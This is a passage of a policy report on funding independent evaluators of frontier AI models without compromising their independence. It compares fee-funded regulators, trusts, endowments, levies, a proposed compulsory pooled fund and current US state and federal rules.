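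FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that they could not confirm the link in the agency's own records. Carpenter's team revised its data and stood by the general finding, and in 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Difficult cases may take longer to review, so some of these drugs could have been riskier from the start. If the deadlines did cause harm, the fees may not be to blame, since Congress could impose the same deadlines on a regulator funded entirely by taxes. However, the drug companies paid for faster reviews, and AI developers that give evaluators a few days to test a model also get quick evaluations, without paying for extra staff.

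### Nuclear inspectors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses. Congress decides how much the commission may spend, and the law requires it to recover most of that in fees. The commission publishes its fees each year after inviting public comments. An operating reactor pays about $5 million a year, plus an hourly rate for inspections. The fees go to the Treasury. A plant can't choose its inspector, bargain over the fee or withhold payment after a bad report, and it would risk its licence if it tried.

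Most nuclear plants have at least two resident inspectors, who work on site every day and can go almost anywhere without an escort. They are the closest existing model for embedded AI evaluators. The inspectors are federal employees on government salaries and can't own shares in companies that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates. They must move after seven years at most, so that they don't become too friendly with the people they inspect. But each new inspector has to learn a complicated plant, and a similar rule for AI would use up scarce staff.

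These protections did not prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2001 the commission's staff wanted the plant to shut down by the end of the year to check for cracks, but the commission let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. No fee depended on the decision, but the commission's inspector general concluded that the commission had allowed the delay largely to limit the cost to the owner.

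Pressure can also come through the legislature. Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, later described threatening in 1998 to cut it by about a third unless the commission changed its approach to regulation. No single plant could have made that threat, but every plant would have paid lower fees if he had carried it out.

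## How could AI oversight be paid for without compromising it?

American drug companies and nuclear plants pay for much of their own inspection, but they can't choose the inspector or refuse to pay after a bad report. Several other bodies have also partly separated those who pay from those who judge. The table compares six designs. The first four come from other fields, donor pools already fund some AI evaluators, and the endowment is hypothetical.

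| Design | Where the money comes from | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can cut the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| US audit regulator (PCAOB) | A compulsory fee on public companies and broker-dealers | The PCAOB inspects auditors, but companies still hire the auditors | The Securities and Exchange Commission |
| Reviews ordered by the UK financial regulator | The firm under review | The regulator or the firm | Nobody, since each review is paid for separately |
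| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | The trust holds the members' contracts | Meta, by not refilling the trust |
| Health Effects Institute | The US government and the motor industry | Committees separate from the sponsors | Either sponsor |
| Pool of donors | Several philanthropists | The pool's staff | Any donor, by leaving |
| Endowment | One large gift | Trustees | Nobody, though investments can lose value |

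### The levy behind American audits

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit, to oversee auditors after the Enron scandal. The PCAOB collects a yearly fee from companies, and Thomson Reuters put the total at $306 million for 2026. A company that doesn't pay faces legal action, so no company can punish the PCAOB for a harsh inspection by withholding the fee.

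The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has far more power over the PCAOB because it must approve the PCAOB's budget. In October 2025 the PCAOB's members proposed cutting their own salaries by 20%. The final budget cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' by 42% (CFO Brew, 2026). It also cut total spending by 9.4%, to $362.1 million. The members voted for that total in December (PCAOB, 2025), a month before the SEC approved it. The PCAOB expected to lose 47 of its 864 staff during the year. Thomson Reuters attributes the cuts to pressure from the SEC, which apparently didn't need to reject a budget to get them.

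King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, calling this control over the budget "a crucial check" on the PCAOB and saying that the fee "functions as a tax". He has a point, because a body that can tax companies should answer to somebody. But Atkins also favours lighter regulation, and a different chair might have raised the budget. A levy protects an overseer from the companies that pay it, but the overseer still depends on the officials who approve it.

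The PCAOB's fee also pays only for overseeing auditors, not for the audits themselves. The PCAOB is therefore a good precedent for a body that inspects AI evaluators, which *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends creating, but a weaker one for funding the evaluations through a levy.

### Reviews that a regulator orders

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates British financial firms and can require a firm to undergo a review by an independent expert, known as a "skilled person". Kalkar and colleagues explain that the firm pays for the review whether it or the FCA appoints the expert. The cost of a big investigation therefore doesn't come out of the FCA's budget.

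When the FCA appoints the expert, the expert has little reason to please the firm. When the firm appoints the expert, an expert who wants more of this work has some of the same reasons to be lenient as an ordinary auditor, though the FCA asked for the report and can judge its quality. The larger weakness is that a review happens only if the regulator orders one, which it won't do unless it suspects a problem. Kalkar and colleagues note that an AI version would need a clear threshold for ordering reviews. Such reviews would work better as a second check on regular assessments than as a replacement for them.

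### Trusts, joint funding and endowments

Meta's Oversight Board hears users' appeals against the company's decisions about their posts. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back. The trust started with $130 million over six years. It also holds the members' contracts, and no one can end them without the agreement of separate trustees, who serve fixed terms. With these protections, members who criticise Meta have little to fear from it in the short run.

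This protection weakens as the money runs down. A trust that starts with six years' money has less than two years' left during the fifth year, and the members know that only Meta is likely to refill it. Meta has added money from time to time, including in 2026, but the arrangement relies on its goodwill. An AI developer that copied the design could promise to top up the trust every year so that it always held five years' money. If the developer stopped paying after a damaging report, the evaluator would have five years to find another funder.

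The Health Effects Institute studies how air pollution affects health, with money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. The agency regulates the industry, so a finding that pleases one sponsor may well annoy the other. The institute's research and review committees judge projects independently of the sponsors and of each other. The closest equivalent in AI is the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, but it lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. The Health Effects Institute's rule that sponsors don't judge projects is stricter and would be easy to copy.

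Joint funding works only while both sponsors stay. If the industry paid half and then left, the institute would lose that income and start to look like an arm of the regulator. The institute's subject is also less sensitive than an AI evaluator's, because a general study of air pollution threatens a car maker less than a test of its newest product would.

An endowment would remove the need for renewals, because a donor gives a large sum once and the evaluator covers its costs from the investment returns. If the trustees spent 5% of the fund each year, METR would have needed about $164 million to cover the $8.2 million it spent in 2024. An evaluator the size of the British institute, which has roughly $80 million a year, would need $1.6 billion. If the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest in its project with Accenture were an endowment, it would provide $50 million a year indefinitely.

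An endowment would prevent anyone from cutting an evaluator's budget after an unwelcome report, but it would also protect that budget after years of poor work. The donor would still influence the evaluator by writing its purpose and choosing the first trustees. The trustees would also have to avoid investing in AI companies, or the evaluator's income would rise and fall with the companies it judged.

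### Pools of donors, and insurers

A pool like Astralis's limits any single donor's power over the evaluators it supports. This protection is weaker when one donor grows much larger than the rest or, like Dustin Moskovitz in the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also finances another large funder.

AI companies have their own pooled fund, the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. According to Tech Policy Press, the independent Meridian Institute ran it at first. An outside manager can stop companies from picking the recipients, but the contributors still decide whether to refill the fund.

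Insurers could also pay for evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls them natural clients for auditors because they lose money if they misjudge a risk, whereas a developer may gain from a flattering report. Insurer funding works well for ordinary losses but less well for catastrophes, because policies have limits. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and the developer's policy pays out at most $100 million. The expected damage is $100 million, but the insurer's expected loss is $100,000, so the insurer would have little reason to pay for a thorough investigation of that risk.

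*Frontier AI Auditing* does not recommend a particular way of paying auditors because there is little evidence on the alternatives. Several of its many co-authors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch AI, so some of the people a new payment system would affect appear to be undecided too.

### A compulsory pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose the most detailed design, a law that would make AI companies pay in advance for independent verification. Fees would depend on how much work each company's models are likely to need, with a sliding scale for smaller firms. Companies that use AI built by others would contribute as the scheme grew. The economic argument is that developers know most about the risks they create but may spend too little on understanding them.

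One body would accredit evaluators and check the quality of their work. A fund administrator, housed within that body but with its own governors, would collect the fees, assign evaluators and pay them. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern it. A publicly accountable body would approve the fund's budget, as the SEC does for the PCAOB.

Evaluators would bid for each job with a plan stating the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they needed. An independent committee would check the bids for expertise, staffing and security, then compare prices only among those that passed. If several evaluators qualified, it would rotate the work among them or hold a competition. It would also consider their records in quality reviews, so that careful evaluators got more work.

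Evaluators would receive their fees at agreed milestones, such as delivering a package of evidence, and would not earn more for finding more or fewer faults. The administrator wouldn't need to see the findings, so it could not reward evaluators for findings it liked. The money would be held in five accounts.

| Account | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| Core verification | The assigned evaluations |
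| Protected reserve | Repeating evaluations, retesting and responding to incidents |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Training, reusable methods and tests of evaluators' skill |
| Public reporting | Publishing combined findings |
| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, security, appeals and financial audits |

The protected reserve matters most for independence. If an evaluator passes a model that later causes harm, someone has to pay for a second review, which both the developer and the original evaluator may not want. Neither could veto spending from the reserve. The account for new entrants addresses the shortage of qualified people, which assigning evaluators would not relieve.

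The design resembles the Gujarat experiment, except that Gujarat's researchers assigned auditors by lottery, while Kalkar and colleagues want a committee to choose evaluators on merit. A committee can match a biology specialist to a biological risk, but companies can also try to influence it. A lottery among the bids that pass the technical check would keep most of that benefit and leave less room for influence.

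Most of the necessary institutions either don't exist or have no mandate for this work. Kalkar and colleagues also don't say how large the fund should be or how to divide it among the accounts.

### What 0.05% of AI spending would raise

In their July 2025 Tech Policy Press article, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed that the leading companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Capital spending is money for long-lasting assets such as data centres. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors who worked with a single company would rotate after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum would start the fund, so the plan relied on companies agreeing to join.

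The leading companies' capital spending at the time ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion a year. The contributions follow directly:

$19 billion × 0.0005 = $9.5 million

$100 billion × 0.0005 = $50 million

Five companies paying an average of $30 million would raise $150 million a year, slightly more than the $137 million or so that METR, Transluce, Epoch AI and the British and American government evaluators have between them.

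The contribution would rise automatically with spending. A company whose capital spending doubled from $100 billion in 2025 to $200 billion in 2026 would owe $100 million in 2026, more than the British institute's yearly budget. If Anthropic put all $15 billion from its 2026 deal into data centres within a year, it would owe $7.5 million. That is less than 4% of the $200 million a year it expects to invest with Accenture, so the rate looks low for a company that already takes evaluation seriously.

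Basing the charge on capital spending creates a loophole, because a developer that rents its computers has little capital spending. It would pay far less than a company that owned its data centres and trained an equally powerful model. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives that became the leading federal proposal that year, contains a better measure, though for a different purpose. It counts all spending on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, however a company records it in its accounts. Its top category starts at $10 billion over three years. A charge of 0.05% would come to $5 million for a company at that threshold, or about $1.7 million a year.

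### What the rules require now

No American law or leading bill takes the choice of assessor away from the developer. The table shows the main rules on payment.

| Rule | Must developers have an assessment? | Who picks the assessor? | What limits the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | No | Whoever wants the assessment | Reasonable market rates, with no payment tied to results |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers, every year from 2028 | The developer | No payment tied to results, and no financial interest in each other |
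| FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | Large developers, every year | The developer | The same limits as in Illinois |
| FRONTIER Act: independent verification | The largest developers, with reports at least every six months | The developer, from licensed organisations | Regulations to be written later |

A ban on payment by results prevents only the most direct kind of bribery, because an auditor could still lose a client's future business by reporting honestly. All three measures would leave that risk in place.

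The Californian law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for approving IVOs. The agency must consider whether an IVO's operations or management depend on the company it assesses, and whether the IVO keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgement. An IVO could therefore earn 95% of its income from one developer and still qualify, unless the agency adds a limit. IVOs must report changes in their funding each year, which would at least make such dependence visible.

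Illinois's rule on financial interests is stricter, and would probably bar Goodfire from auditing Anthropic, which has invested in it. Accenture is a harder case because it earns money from Anthropic's models but, as far as is known, owns no part of the company. The audit covers whether a developer has met its obligations under the law and how well its internal controls work, so it need not include new tests of a model. A company that first qualifies as a large frontier developer after the audit duty begins gets 90 days' grace, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the threshold for a large frontier developer at $500 million in revenue the previous year.

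The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring an IVO to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it. The government could also order extra assessments to check an IVO's findings, much as the FCA orders reviews. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give IVOs a strong reason not to be lenient, though it depends on somebody discovering the failure. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on the independence of IVOs.

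The bill includes a compulsory fee on large developers, but only to cover the cost of registering them. Extending the fee to pay for verification would require little new text in the bill, but it would matter a great deal in practice because the government would then have to decide how much verification to buy.

The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) it went to two House committees in July 2026. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing their own auditing duties on developers for catastrophic risk, and names Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it targets. Any successor bill could also affect state law.

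Connecticut is running a smaller trial, in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs and a policy institute evaluates the programme and makes recommendations (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Companies join voluntarily, and Kalkar and colleagues report that a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. The evaluation could produce some of the missing evidence on how to pay IVOs if the state tried more than one payment method.

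The European Union relies on a code of practice that developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed it. Signatories must have independent external evaluations, including after a model goes on sale, but *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that this duty applies only if they can find qualified assessors. The exception is sensible while assessors are scarce, but it also gives a reluctant developer a reason to want them to stay scarce.

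The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, has the nearest deadline. Reuters reported that December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, four weeks after the announcement. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January, so the companies will choose auditors before anyone has settled what some of the work should measure. A company in a hurry will probably hire a firm it already knows. Kalkar and colleagues think this voluntary approach could devalue IVOs.

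### Cost

The largest developers could easily afford a levy, but a fixed charge would take a larger share of smaller developers' revenue. A $5 million assessment would cost a company at Illinois's $500 million threshold 1% of its yearly revenue. The FRONTIER Act's lower category starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The same assessment would cost a company at that threshold almost a third of its average yearly revenue, though only 1.5% of its average yearly AI spending.

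*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that small companies might give up on launching products if they couldn't afford even a basic audit. A sliding scale would reduce this risk. Basing fees on each company's spending instead of charging per audit would also help, because the largest companies would then pay most of the cost of assessing smaller ones. The largest companies would rightly object that they were subsidising their rivals, but the public also has an interest in knowing whether a smaller developer's model is dangerous.

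### Losing the best evaluators

A developer may know better than a committee which evaluators can find the flaws in its model, and an assigned evaluator might waste weeks learning what the company's preferred one already knows. Kalkar and colleagues propose approving each evaluator only for particular kinds of work and letting several form a team when none has all the skills needed. Developers could advise on a job's technical requirements but couldn't vote on who got it.

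The shortage of evaluators is harder to design around. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside assessment of frontier AI. If just two organisations can test a model for a certain danger, each returns every other time under rotation, and the developer can treat both as long-term partners. An AI fund might have to spend heavily on training evaluators and supporting new organisations for several years before assigning evaluators to developers made much difference.

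### Capture of the fund

A pooled fund moves the conflict of interest from the evaluators to the fund. Companies that can no longer choose a lenient evaluator may instead lobby for a smaller budget, weaker standards or friendlier committee members. This temptation is greater when few companies pay. If 5,000 public companies shared the PCAOB's $280.3 million fee for public companies equally, each would pay about $56,000, and a 10% cut would save each $5,600. If six AI developers equally shared a levy of $150 million a year, a 10% cut would save each $2.5 million a year, enough to pay for a lot of lobbying.

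The SEC used its power over the PCAOB's budget to cut it, even though the PCAOB has many payers, and Kalkar and colleagues would give a public body the same power. They suggest that it may be wise to protect the body that approves evaluators from political shifts and funding restrictions, but the fund would need this protection just as much. Lawmakers could require the fund to keep a reserve and set its budget for several years at a time, so that one hostile official couldn't cut it quickly.

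Paying for all evaluation through one compulsory fund would also be risky, because every evaluator would be affected if the fund's managers became timid. At present, if Coefficient Giving loses interest in an evaluator, other donors can step in, though few could replace it fully. Evaluators with their own donors, such as METR, would be a useful check on the fund, so lawmakers should be careful not to make the fund's approval a condition of testing models.

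### Slow assignment

Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers release a new model about every two months. If the committee gave evaluators two weeks to bid, took two weeks to choose one and gave the developer a week to object, the evaluator would have less than four weeks to work before the next model appeared. Developers would complain about delays, and lawmakers might respond by letting them pick their own evaluators again.

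The fund could avoid most of the delay by assigning an evaluator to a developer for a fixed term instead of for each model. The evaluator would get to know the developer's systems, and one assignment would cover every release during the term. Koivula and Tlaie's rotation plan, based on the rules for auditors of listed British companies, would limit the risk of the evaluator becoming too close to the developer. At the current pace of releases, a three-year term would cover about eighteen new models from one developer.
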